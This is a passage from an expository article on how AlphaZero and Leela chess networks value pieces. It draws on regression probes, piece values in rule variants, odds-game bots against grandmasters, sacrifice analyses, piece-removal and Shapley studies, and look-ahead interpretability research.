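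0.36 / (0.36 + σ²).

With the same weight of 0.6, material explains 90% of the variance if σ is 0.2, half if σ is 0.6, and only 20% if σ is 1.2. The published weights therefore support a ranking, with material ahead of the others early in training and mobility and king safety gaining on it later. They don't show that the six concepts together account for most of what the value head computes.

A weight measured in standard deviations also depends on the positions used. If each pawn adds 0.2 to the raw score and the material difference has a standard deviation of two pawns, the weight of material is 0.4. For the same network, the standard deviation might be four pawns and the weight 0.8 in a collection of beginners' games, where one side is often far ahead.

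### Kramnik's view of the half-trained versions

Kramnik's judgements provide a check that doesn't depend on Stockfish's formulas. McGrath and colleagues took four versions from a single training run, generated 100 games between each of three pairs, and asked Kramnik to compare the versions' play before he had seen any of the other results.

| Training steps of the two versions | Results for the later version | Kramnik's assessment |
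|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier version misjudges material in complicated positions and loses it in bad exchanges. The later one has a solid grasp of it. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier version may underestimate the later one's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and it overestimates its own attacks. |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later version judges much better which attacks will succeed. It sometimes accepts a sacrifice, defends and wins with the extra material. |

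The results for the last pair add up to only 80 games, and the article does not explain the difference.

The order in which Kramnik saw these concepts improve matches the regression. He saw material become reliable between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, when its weight in the regression was growing, and the treatment of king safety improve after that. He also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger than its predecessor in every respect, not just in king safety. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he noticed less difference in quiet positional play and in endgames.

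Doggers reports that in an earlier version of the paper, Kramnik also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. The researchers looked into this with games from two sets of openings, one leading to sharp play and the other to quiet play. They found some circumstantial support but said that the order in which the program acquires skills needs further work.

A single weight for king safety can't capture what Kramnik describes in his comments on sacrifices. The 64,000-step version would give up material for an attack, which often worked against the 32,000-step version. The 128,000-step version correctly predicted that some of these attacks would fail, and took the material. Putting less weight on king safety would have lowered its rating of all attacks, including the good ones. According to Kramnik, it had instead become better at distinguishing good attacks from bad ones.

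Two networks can have the same fitted weights even if only one of them distinguishes attacks that will succeed from attacks that will fail. Suppose that one network gives every attack of a certain kind a value of 0.6, while the other gives 1.2 to the half that will succeed and 0 to the half that will fail. Both average 0.6, but the second network needs more information about the position to value each attack, such as how many defenders can reach the king in time.

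Kramnik, though, was watching complete programs that used search as well as the network. The 128,000-step version may have recognised a failing attack partly because its search found the defence, and partly because its policy head suggested better defensive moves to search. The games therefore don't isolate the value head the way the regression does.

### Human positions and missing interactions

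The value regression describes how AlphaZero's network evaluates positions from human games, although the network learned from its own games. Human games may also make material look less valuable than it is. Strong players usually resign when they are a piece down without compensation, so positions in which someone plays on a piece down are more likely to include compensation. Positions from the middle of an exchange have a similar effect, since the side that is behind is about to win the material back. Both effects would lower the fitted weights of the pieces, but they may not change the ratios much, because they lower the weight of the pawn as well.

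To find out whether the value of material depends on king safety, one would have to add a term in which the two are multiplied together. With m for the material difference in pawns, and k equal to +1 when the king of the side with the extra material is safe and −1 when it is under attack, the model becomes

raw score ≈ w₁m + w₂k + w₃mk.

An extra pawn now adds w₁ + w₃k, which depends on king safety. With w₁ = 0.175 and w₃ = 0.125, the pawn is worth 0.3 when the king is safe and 0.05 when it is not. McGrath and colleagues' model has no product terms of this kind, so it fixes w₃ at zero. Fitted to such a network, it would give the pawn a single intermediate weight, and that weight would not show whether the pawn's value varies with king safety or is always the same.

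A measure of fit would at least have limited how large these interactions could be. If the sum of the six concepts explained 95% of the variation in the raw score, the interactions it misses and the concepts left off the list could together account for only the remaining 5%. A low figure would have been harder to interpret, because the unexplained variation could come from interactions or from other concepts with fixed values of their own. Even a figure of 95% would apply to human games as a whole, so an interaction that matters a great deal in one position out of a hundred could easily be part of the other 5%.

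## Do learned piece values change with the rules and with the opponent?

A piece-count regression can at least show whether a piece's average value changes with the rules. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule change. They used the same settings for all ten networks and trained each for a million steps.

Each trained program then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move. It chose the first ten moves on each side partly at random so the games would differ. The researchers used the same piece-count formula as McGrath and colleagues, but fitted it to the results of these games instead of the value head's output. They also used squared error instead of L1 loss. The weights therefore measure how much each piece helped AlphaZero win. The network's own estimates should be similar, since it learned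 from the same kind of results, but this fit doesn't test that.

### Piece values under other rules

In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, not only on their first move. In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can move one square sideways in addition to their normal moves. The other variants in the table forbid castling, forbid the pawn's double step, or make stalemate (having no legal move while not in check) a loss for the player who cannot move instead of a draw. The last two columns show how much a player loses by giving up a rook for a knight.

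| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Rook for knight, in pawns | Rook for knight, in queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| No-castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 2.05 | 0.22 |
| Pawn one square | 1 | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 2.41 | 0.25 |
| Stalemate=win | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 1.81 | 0.20 |
| Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
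| Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 1.19 | 0.20 |

A rook is worth 2.58 pawns more than a knight in classical chess, but only 1.33 more in Torpedo and 1.19 more in Pawn-sideways. The difference shrinks partly because the new rules make the pawn, the unit of measurement, stronger. Measured in queens, it falls less, from 0.27 to 0.19 in Torpedo and 0.20 in Pawn-sideways.

Even this smaller drop may have little to do with pawns. The same trade loses 0.20 queens in Stalemate=win, where every piece moves as usual. Classical chess stands out mostly because its fitted rook value is high, at 5.63 pawns. Tomašev and colleagues note that the rook is worth between 4.5 and 5.5 pawns in published systems. With the textbook values of 3, 5 and 9, the trade would lose 0.22 queens. Tomašev and colleagues give no margins of error for the fitted values, so the high rook value could be partly chance.

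The pawn's value changes much more clearly. It is worth 0.105 queens in classical chess, 0.140 in Torpedo (a third more) and 0.169 in Pawn-sideways (60% more), while the knight stays between 0.30 and 0.32 queens in all three. The way the pawns were used in the games may explain the rise. In 28.7% of Torpedo games, a pawn used the new double step to reach the far edge and promote. In Pawn-sideways, 11.4% of all moves were sideways pawn moves, and AlphaZero often traded a knight or bishop for two pawns, which roughly matches the values in the table.

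So the learned values depend on what a piece can do under the rules. Each network learned from scratch, so a pawn with more useful moves could become more valuable only by helping to win games. But a small change in a piece's powers may not noticeably change its value. Pawns are slower in Pawn-one-square chess, yet a queen is still worth about nine and a half of them.

These are ten separate networks, though, and each learned its values under one set of rules, so none of them adjusts the value of a pawn when the rules change. The comparison uses context-free values from different networks, and it does not show how much a piece's value varies with the position within a single network.

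Self-capture chess, another of the nine variants, lets players take their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of its games, usually taking a pawn, for instance to clear a path for an attack. Yet the fitted piece values are close to the classical ones, with the knight at 3.10 pawns and the queen at 9.42. These values are averages, so they can look normal even when the program regularly captures its own pawns. As with other sacrifices, giving up those pawns doesn't prove that they had lost their value.

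In all ten rule sets, an extra piece helps its owner on average. Antichess would be a harder test, because a player wins by losing every piece and must capture whenever possible. A network trained only on results would probably give at least some pieces a negative value, although an extra piece also gives its owner more moves to choose from, which might sometimes help. In crazyhouse, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so losing a knight also gives the opponent one. Tomašev and colleagues mention CrazyAra, a crazyhouse program that works much like AlphaZero. It trained on human games first, so any piece values found in it would partly reflect human play.

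### Leela without a piece

AlphaZero's value head learned from games between copies of the same program, so v estimates the result between equal players. Against a weaker opponent, the same position offers better chances. Leela's developers used this to build bots that give odds, meaning they start without one or more pieces, and play people on the chess server Lichess.

The early bots used a normal Leela network with a setting called Contempt. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, Contempt adjusts the value head's output using Elo, chess's standard rating scale. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, Grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as telling the engine that its opponent is, for example, 400 points weaker. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points in eleven games.

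Suppose the network gives one position a 10% chance of a win, 80% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and another position 40%, 20% and 40%. Both have a value of 0. With Contempt, the second gets the higher value, because a weaker opponent will lose more than half of the games that don't end in a draw.

This worked less well as the handicap grew. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network played especially badly without its bishops. It seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and overlooked the resulting weaknesses among its pawns. The input shows which pieces are on the board, but the network had learned from games in which both sides start with bishops.

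In 2024, volunteers began to train networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they started from existing Leela networks and trained them further on knight-odds games between Leela with Contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and runs the bots, puts the number of training games at between 100,000 and 500,000 per network. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of the games, says in the same thread that the two sides never switch colours. The network's evaluations therefore come to reflect strong play from one colour and human-like play from the other.

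Training on games in which White is the stronger player but starts without a knight changes what the value head predicts. If White scores 60% in those games, the correct value for the starting position is +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, whereas a network trained on games between equals should put it well below zero. When the bot plays Black, the developers swap the colours before the network evaluates the position, because the network has learned that White is the stronger player.

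The search also had to change, because an ordinary search finds the opponent's best replies as it examines more positions, and so it rejects traps that would catch a person. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) replaced it with a search that examines the opponent's replies normally up to a set number of visits. It then freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks later replies at random in those proportions.

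Imagine a trap with one good reply, which leaves Leela at −0.8, and one natural mistake, which leaves it at +0.6. If the good reply has 40% of the visits when the search freezes them, the trap keeps an average value of

0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04.

An ordinary search would give most of its visits to the good reply, so the trap's average value would fall towards −0.8. If the alternative is a quiet move worth −0.5, the ordinary search selects the quiet move, while the new search selects the trap.

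Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Ordinary search won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% with 800, and 25% with 20,000. The new search won 37%, 58% and 82% at the same settings. Leela started every game without its queen, so the gap at 20,000 positions comes from how the searches treat the opponent's replies.

### Results against human players

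Most of the published results come from the project itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers the matches with grandmasters David Navara and Awonder Liang. The newspaper VnExpress reported Joel Benjamin's match in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Two forum posts by Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, cover Hikaru Nakamura's games. The other rook-odds results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and those for 2026 come from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Marcogio9 gives the score against Aleksandr Lenderman. In "queen for knight" games, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight.

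| Date | Handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | Navara | Rapid and blitz | 3 of 10 |
| By November 2024 | Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5 of 14 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3.5 of 8 |
| May 2025 | Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14 of 16 |
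| After May 2025 | Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5 of 14 |
| February to December 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 44.5 of 59 |
| November 2025 | Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22 of 31 |
| March 2026 | Queen for knight | Mostly international masters | Mostly 3 min | Over 86% of 300 games |
| March 2026 | Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14 of 34 |

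Leela used only Contempt against Navara and an odds network against Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. In games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, it had one win, one draw and four losses against Navara, and six wins, four draws and no losses against Liang. Because the opponents were different and the games were few, these results only roughly measure what the odds network added.

An extra rook is worth more to a person who has more time to think. Leela played rook-odds games against groups of players at blitz and slow time controls. It moved at blitz speed in both, but its results matched a rating of 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in the slow ones. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the longer time control improved human play by about 600 points, compared with the usual 500. People won only five of the 31 slow games, and each winner scored at least 97% on Lichess's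 measure of accuracy.

The assumed opponent also affects how Leela handles draws. The odds network assumes a player strong enough to score about half the points, so after a good opening by the human it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept these draws and score better than they probably would by playing on. This helps explain why Leela's results in the slow games matched a rating of 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall.

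Leela also avoids trading pieces. In an example from a Lichess post, it retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this makes its position objectively worse. An even trade leaves the difference in piece counts unchanged, so material gives no reason to avoid one, but having fewer pieces on the board gives a human opponent fewer chances to go wrong. Sadler adds that the odds-giver often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing a couple of pawns.

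The 2026 queen-for-knight bot used a network trained for rook odds. Xiong was the only player to beat it over the required 30 games, although several other grandmasters tried. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Kaufman expects the bots to perform several hundred points worse at long time controls, and says that a person who loses with a full extra queen has usually made a fairly obvious blunder. The scores therefore measure how well people use extra material against Leela, and the extra material should still win with best play on both sides.

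The Leela Chess Zero project has also used its results to estimate piece values. In 2024 it gave a knight 3.0 points, a rook 4.6 and a queen 9.0, with each point worth about 70 Elo, so playing without a knight lowers Leela's rating by roughly 210 points and playing without a queen by 630. By December 2025 the estimates were 3.0, 4.0 and 8.0, with the pawn in front of the king's bishop as the unit. A rook is then worth only 1.33 knights, compared with 1.85 in Tomašev and colleagues' fit to self-play. The project argues that the usual values suit the endgame better than the starting position, where the rook is still shut in the corner. Which knight is missing may matter too. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Leela scored evenly against Benjamin without its king's knight and did worse without its queen's knight, but eight games are too few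 to be sure.

Pricing each point at 70 Elo treats the opponent's weakness as a fixed bonus that can make up for missing material. In terms of the raw score,

u = a·m + s,

where m is the material difference, a is the value of one pawn, and s is the bonus for being the stronger player. A weaker opponent raises s and may leave a unchanged. But a could also be smaller against someone who uses extra material badly. Match scores alone can't separate the two. One way to do so would be to fit the same piece-count regression to the value outputs of a normal network and an odds network on the same positions, with a separate constant for each.

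## What does a sacrifice show about how a network values material?

A program could play the same sacrifices as AlphaZero while giving every piece a fixed value, so the sacrifices are not direct evidence that the value of a piece changes with the position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full match results against Stockfish, that the program "seems to place less value on" material and gives it up early for gains that come much later.

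### AlphaZero's sacrifices against Stockfish

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games in the main match and lost 6. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The best-known sacrifices come from games that Matthew Sadler chose as his favourites, so we can't infer from them how often AlphaZero sacrifices or how often a sacrifice fails.

*AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in one of these games, known as "Exactly how to attack". In another, "Endgame class", AlphaZero had a far-advanced pawn that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. It let a knight take this pawn while advancing pawns on the other side of the board, which shut Stockfish's king in the corner. In exchange for the pawn, AlphaZero greatly reduced Stockfish's mobility, leaving it with a useless knight, a rook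 tied to its back row and no way to stop one of AlphaZero's pawns from promoting.

Sadler and Regan (2019), in *Game Changer*, suggest that the value network can take account of how mobility affects the value of material, instead of scoring the two separately. They offer this as a likely explanation and did not measure it. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's engineers, gave them a slightly different account. He explained that older programs have to give mobility and attack scores low weights because they apply them in almost every position, whereas a neural network can learn to weight an attack heavily only where it matters. On this account, the value of the attack varies with the position, but a pawn could still be worth the same in every position.

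Sadler and Regan also print some of AlphaZero's evaluations from "Exactly how to attack". At move 30, AlphaZero was two pawns behind, but a very short search put its expected score at 65.7%, counting a draw as half a win. This is an average over the positions searched, although the scores for some individual moves are probably direct outputs of the value head. The search shares in the printed table are consistent with a total of 67 visits, so a move with a 1.5% share was visited once and evaluated once by the network. Six moves have that share, and their expected scores are between 65.9% and 68.7%.

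On the scale from −1 to +1, those scores correspond to values of 0.32 to 0.37, or raw scores of about 0.33 to 0.39. If a pawn adds 0.2 to the raw score, as assumed earlier, two missing pawns should give −0.4, so something else about the position must have added 0.7 to 0.8. AlphaZero's advantage did not depend on a long search, although the search changed its choice of move. The policy head initially ranked a bishop retreat first, but AlphaZero eventually advanced its central pawn, which opened a diagonal towards Black's king.

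### One game, move by move

Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, annotates a complete game that AlphaZero won as White in its first match with Stockfish, in 2017. Each square's name is a letter for the column, starting from White's left, and a number for the row, starting from White's side. The table's last column uses the textbook piece values of 3, 5 and 9.

| Move | What happens | White's material balance |
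|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | White advances a pawn to the centre, and Black wins it with a knight. | −1 |
| 22–29 | White places its rooks on f6 and d6, deep in Black's half. | −1 |
| 42 | White's pawn reaches h6, beside Black's king. | −1 |
| 44 | Black's queen takes the pawn on e5. | −2 |
| 45 | White's rook attacks the queen, which retreats to the corner at h8. | −2 |
| 47 | White gives up a rook for a knight. | −4 |
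| 49–50 | White's other rook returns to f6, and the queen protects it. | −4 |
| 52–56 | White wins two pawns. | −2 |
| 56–57 | Black gives up the queen for the rook on f6. | +2 |
| 60 | Black resigns. | +2 |

The first sacrifice, of a pawn, was already known before AlphaZero played it. Keene notes that Black's 15th move was new, but that players had tried many others in the same position. At move 29 he sees a severe restriction of Black's mobility, but no immediate winning combination for White. White was behind in material for almost 50 moves.

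White's rook sacrifice at move 47 removed what Keene calls Black's only useful active piece. By move 50, Black's queen could only move to g7, where White's pawn would capture it, or take the protected rook on f6. The textbook count still gave Black nine points for this queen and put White four points behind. Not counting the queen, White was five points ahead.

Stockfish played this game under conditions that critics considered unfair. McGourty lists a small memory, an unusual number of processor cores and a fixed minute per move. The later 1,000-game match addressed most of these complaints, and AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. But winning a game does not prove that every sacrifice in it was sound.

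### Three explanations of a sacrifice

The simplest explanation for a sacrifice is that search finds a way to regain the material or force checkmate, which doesn't require the program to value the piece unusually. This is unlikely for the pawn lost at move 8 in Keene's game, because the material balance did not turn in White's favour until move 57. It is more plausible for the rook given up at move 47, because White shut Black's queen in the corner only two moves later. The network can also predict short exchanges without search, as McGrath and colleagues' layer 10 probe suggested for queens about to be captured.

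The program might instead assign material a fixed value and assign the compensation a higher one. Suppose a knight always adds 0.45 to the raw score, and giving it up creates an attack that adds 0.55. The sacrifice then raises the raw score by 0.10.

The knight may also be worth less in this position. It might add only 0.10 here, perhaps because it is far from the action, while the attack adds 0.20. The sacrifice would again raise the raw score by 0.10.

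A program that gives up a knight for an attack may value the knight highly or very little. It plays the same move in both cases, and its evaluations before and after the move can also be the same. Those evaluations show only the difference between what the player gains and loses. If the difference is 0.10, the knight could have any value, provided that the attack is worth 0.10 more. More examples of sacrifices would not settle the knight's value, since each new position brings its own unknown amount of compensation.

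DeepMind's remark that AlphaZero puts less value on material could also mean that it gives pieces fixed values that are lower than Stockfish's. The published piece values can't settle this because they are expressed only as multiples of a pawn's value.

### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero's preferred lines

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues examined what AlphaZero's network represents when AlphaZero prefers an unusual plan. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then ran a search on each position and compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected because they had lower values or fewer visits.

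They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected line, they found the vector w that

minimises ‖w‖₁, subject to w·z⁺ₜ ≥ w·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The method resembles a sparse linear probe, except that it isn't given a human concept to predict. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the search, to make a vector less likely to fit by chance.

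Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on the concept's own positions had to help more than training on random ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
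- **Novelty.** They checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games, using 17,184 positions of each kind. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. One had a rating between 2600 and 2700, and the others were between 2700 and 2800. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

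| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Because the puzzles varied in difficulty, the improvement could partly reflect easier puzzles. It could also partly reflect practice at guessing what AlphaZero would play.

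Schut and colleagues describe one concept as playing with more space and better-placed pieces but less material. In one puzzle, White is a pawn behind and slowly advances the pawns in front of its own king, without trying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster found the first move before any teaching and, after seeing the analysis, described White's position as compensation with "zero counterplay". In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero's evaluation was that the rook would be badly placed there, and it continued advancing a pawn. The researchers concluded that the grandmaster had not learned this concept.

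The researchers use the phrase "despite having less material" to describe what the puzzles have in common. The vector separates the lines that AlphaZero prefers from the ones it rejects, but it could do so by tracking space or active rooks, without any change in how much AlphaZero values a pawn. The researchers also found that adding concept vectors to the activations made AlphaZero better at solving puzzles on the matching theme, but they tested this with human-labelled concepts and measured the policy head's moves, not the value output.

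Their most informative example of how AlphaZero values material is a queen sacrifice in its analysis of another puzzle. White gives up the queen for a bishop, a knight and a pawn. White is better afterwards if Black's h-pawn is on h6, where it leaves the king vulnerable, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7. So AlphaZero first moves a bishop to provoke the pawn forward.

The two versions of the position have the same pieces, so the difference in evaluation must come from the placement of one pawn. The soundness of the sacrifice therefore depends on context, but the comparison doesn't show why. With the pawn on h6, the attack may be worth more, or Black's extra queen may be worth less because it has to defend the king.

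### The piece-removal test

To test whether a piece's value is fixed or falls during an attack, researchers could remove the same kind of piece from a quiet position and an attacking position, then compare how far the raw score drops. Each drop directly measures Δ(C), the effect of the piece in a given context.

Suppose a side's raw score in a quiet position is 0.45 with an extra knight and 0 without it. In an attacking position, the raw score with the knight is 1.0. If the knight's value is fixed, removing it should again lower the score by 0.45, to 0.55. If its value is lower during an attack, the score might fall only to 0.9.

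| | Quiet position | Attack, fixed price | Attack, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score with the knight | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw score without it | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| **Drop in raw score** | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0.10** |
| v with the knight | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| v without it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| **Drop in v** | **0.42** | **0.26** | **0.05** |

The knight's effect on v falls from 0.42 to 0.26 even when the knight's worth is fixed, because v cannot go above 1.

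A test that removes a piece and measures the drop in the network's evaluation should use the value head without search. Search may find a tactic that exists only because the piece is gone, and the drop would then include that tactic's result. The test should also compare many pairs of positions, since removing a piece can open a line or expose a king.

A knight that takes part in the attack is a poor choice of piece to remove, because its loss also weakens the attack. The drop might then be larger than in the quiet position, even if the network gives the knight itself a fixed value.

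Black's trapped queen in Keene's game shows the opposite problem. Suppose a network always values a queen at 1.8, but also gives the opponent 1.6 for trapping it. Removing the queen removes both amounts, so Black's score falls by only 0.2. We could describe the queen as having a fixed value with a separate penalty, or a value that has fallen to 0.2. Under the definitions used here, its value is context-dependent, because the penalty can't exist without the queen. The fixed-value explanation requires compensation that would remain if the piece were removed.

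### Studies that remove pieces

The closest large study is by Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*. They define the value of a piece x in position P as

E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is the evaluation by Stockfish 17 after a search 20 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. They calculated this for every piece except the kings in about 534,000 positions from grandmaster games, which gave more than 12 million piece values. About 1% of the values were missing, either because removing the piece would have left an illegal position or because Stockfish, running on several processor cores, did not behave the same way every time.

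They then trained networks to predict these values. One kind of network received only the piece's type, colour and square, and its average error was 78 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Another also received a compressed description of the whole board, and its error was 65. On Magnus Carlsen's games, some of which were much faster, adding the board description reduced the error from 83 to 73. Making the first kind of network larger hardly reduced its error, so the improvement came from information about the other pieces.

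Tang and colleagues compare a black bishop on g7 in two positions. In one, White's pawns block the bishop. In the other, it supports an attack along an open diagonal. The network that sees the whole board predicts a value of 453 centipawns for the blocked bishop and 950 for the active one. These are predictions, not Stockfish's measurements. The network that doesn't see the board has to give both bishops the same value, 539 centipawns.

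This is good evidence that removing a piece has different effects in different positions, but some of the variation may come from Stockfish's scale. The removal method's values, averaged over all positions and divided by the pawn's value, are 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the larger pieces get low values because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of winning. Once a side has lost a knight's worth of material, each further loss changes the likely result less.

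The v scale would have a similar effect. If a pawn is worth 0.2 and a queen is worth 9.5 pawns, removing a pawn from a level position changes v by 0.20 and removing a queen changes it by 0.96, so the queen appears to be worth 4.8 pawns. If the scale distorts average piece values this much, it may also make the same piece seem less valuable in positions where one side is already well ahead.

Removing a piece can change more than material. In another example, an opening position, the pawns in front of White's two rooks have unusually low values. Tang and colleagues explain that removing either pawn opens a line for the rook behind it. The low value therefore reflects both the loss of a pawn and the gain of a more active rook.

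Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in many combinations instead of one at a time. The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among the members of a group. For each piece, it averages

f(S with the piece) − f(S)

over possible sets S of the other pieces, where f is White's winning chance according to the engine. The kings always stay on the board. There are too many sets to try them all, so in practice the method evaluates a sample of up to 10,000 boards.

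In one position, a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's winning chance, while a trapped black rook contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn has a negative value for White because it blocks a possible checkmate and so contributes to Black's winning chance.

A piece's Shapley value averages its effect over many sampled boards from which other pieces have been removed, so, as Spinnato warns, it is not the drop caused by removing the piece from the actual position. Many of the sampled boards lack the pawns that trap the black rook, so the rook's score of 0.32 may overstate what it contributes while trapped. The winning-chance scale also has a ceiling, which distorts the values. Because the averaging takes place on that scale, converting the final numbers into raw scores would not undo the distortion.

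Spinnato also compares the values Stockfish and Leela give to pieces in a position from a game between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which seems to be the game Keene annotates. White has a rook on f6 and Black has a queen on h8. Stockfish gives the rook a much higher value than the queen, and Leela gives them about the same value, although the queen is worth nearly twice as much as the rook by the textbook count. This is the most direct sign here that an AlphaZero-like program gives a piece an unusual value in a position that arose from a sacrifice. But this is only one position, and the rook's value may be high because it helps to trap the queen.

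Saliency maps highlight the parts of the board that matter most to a program, but they don't measure how much it values each piece. SARFA, a method that Spinnato reviews, changes the board one square at a time and measures the effect on the program's chosen move. A piece can be highlighted because the move captures it or runs into it. McGrath and colleagues mention a test in which chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 saw such maps alongside tactical puzzles.

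None of these studies compares how much an AlphaZero-style network's raw score drops when the same piece is removed from quiet and from attacking positions. Leela's networks are open, and Tang and colleagues have published their data set, so much of what such a test needs is already available. The boards with missing pieces may be the hardest part, because Leela's ordinary network misjudged positions in which it had started without its bishops. A small drop after removing a piece could therefore mean that the network has not properly accounted for the missing piece. Using positions from real games in which one side lost a knight during play would avoid some of this problem, but the positions with and without the knight would then differ in other ways too.

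## Can a learned preference for safety override a winning sacrifice?

A network can favour a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then play another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek collected thousands of examples of this from a Leela network running without search, which plays the move its policy head rates most probable. They argue that the last layers add a learned preference for safe play, which is sometimes strong enough to override the winning move.

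### How the network looks ahead

Leela's policy head solves many puzzles that seem to need calculation, such as a mate in two, without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates how. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine one square at a time. The study uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. The third move of a solution, counting both sides' moves, is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply.

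In one experiment, researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance by adding a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela's network much less likely to play the solution but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran Leela's network on the original position and replaced the activations at a single square with those from the altered copy. If this makes the right move much less likely, the network was using information stored at that square. Replacing the activations at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect.

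An attention head in layer 12 (layers are numbered 0 to 14) carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Cutting only the connection between those two squares, one of the head's 64 × 64 = 4,096, noticeably lowered the score of the right move. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025) extended this work to longer solutions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found look-ahead of up to seven moves. There was also evidence that the network evaluates more than one line, although its behaviour varied greatly with the position.

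### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens, a technique from research on language models, passes an earlier layer's activations to the policy head, which normally receives only the last layer's. This shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

Leela's design makes the logit lens harder to apply, because every layer rescales the activations after adding its own contribution. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling. Their method has no trained parts, unlike some versions of the lens, which train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output. That training would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the output.

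Games between the policies read from different layers tested whether the lens gives meaningful moves. The policy read from the input had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the output. The middle layers therefore play weak but recognisable chess, and much of the improvement comes in the last few layers.

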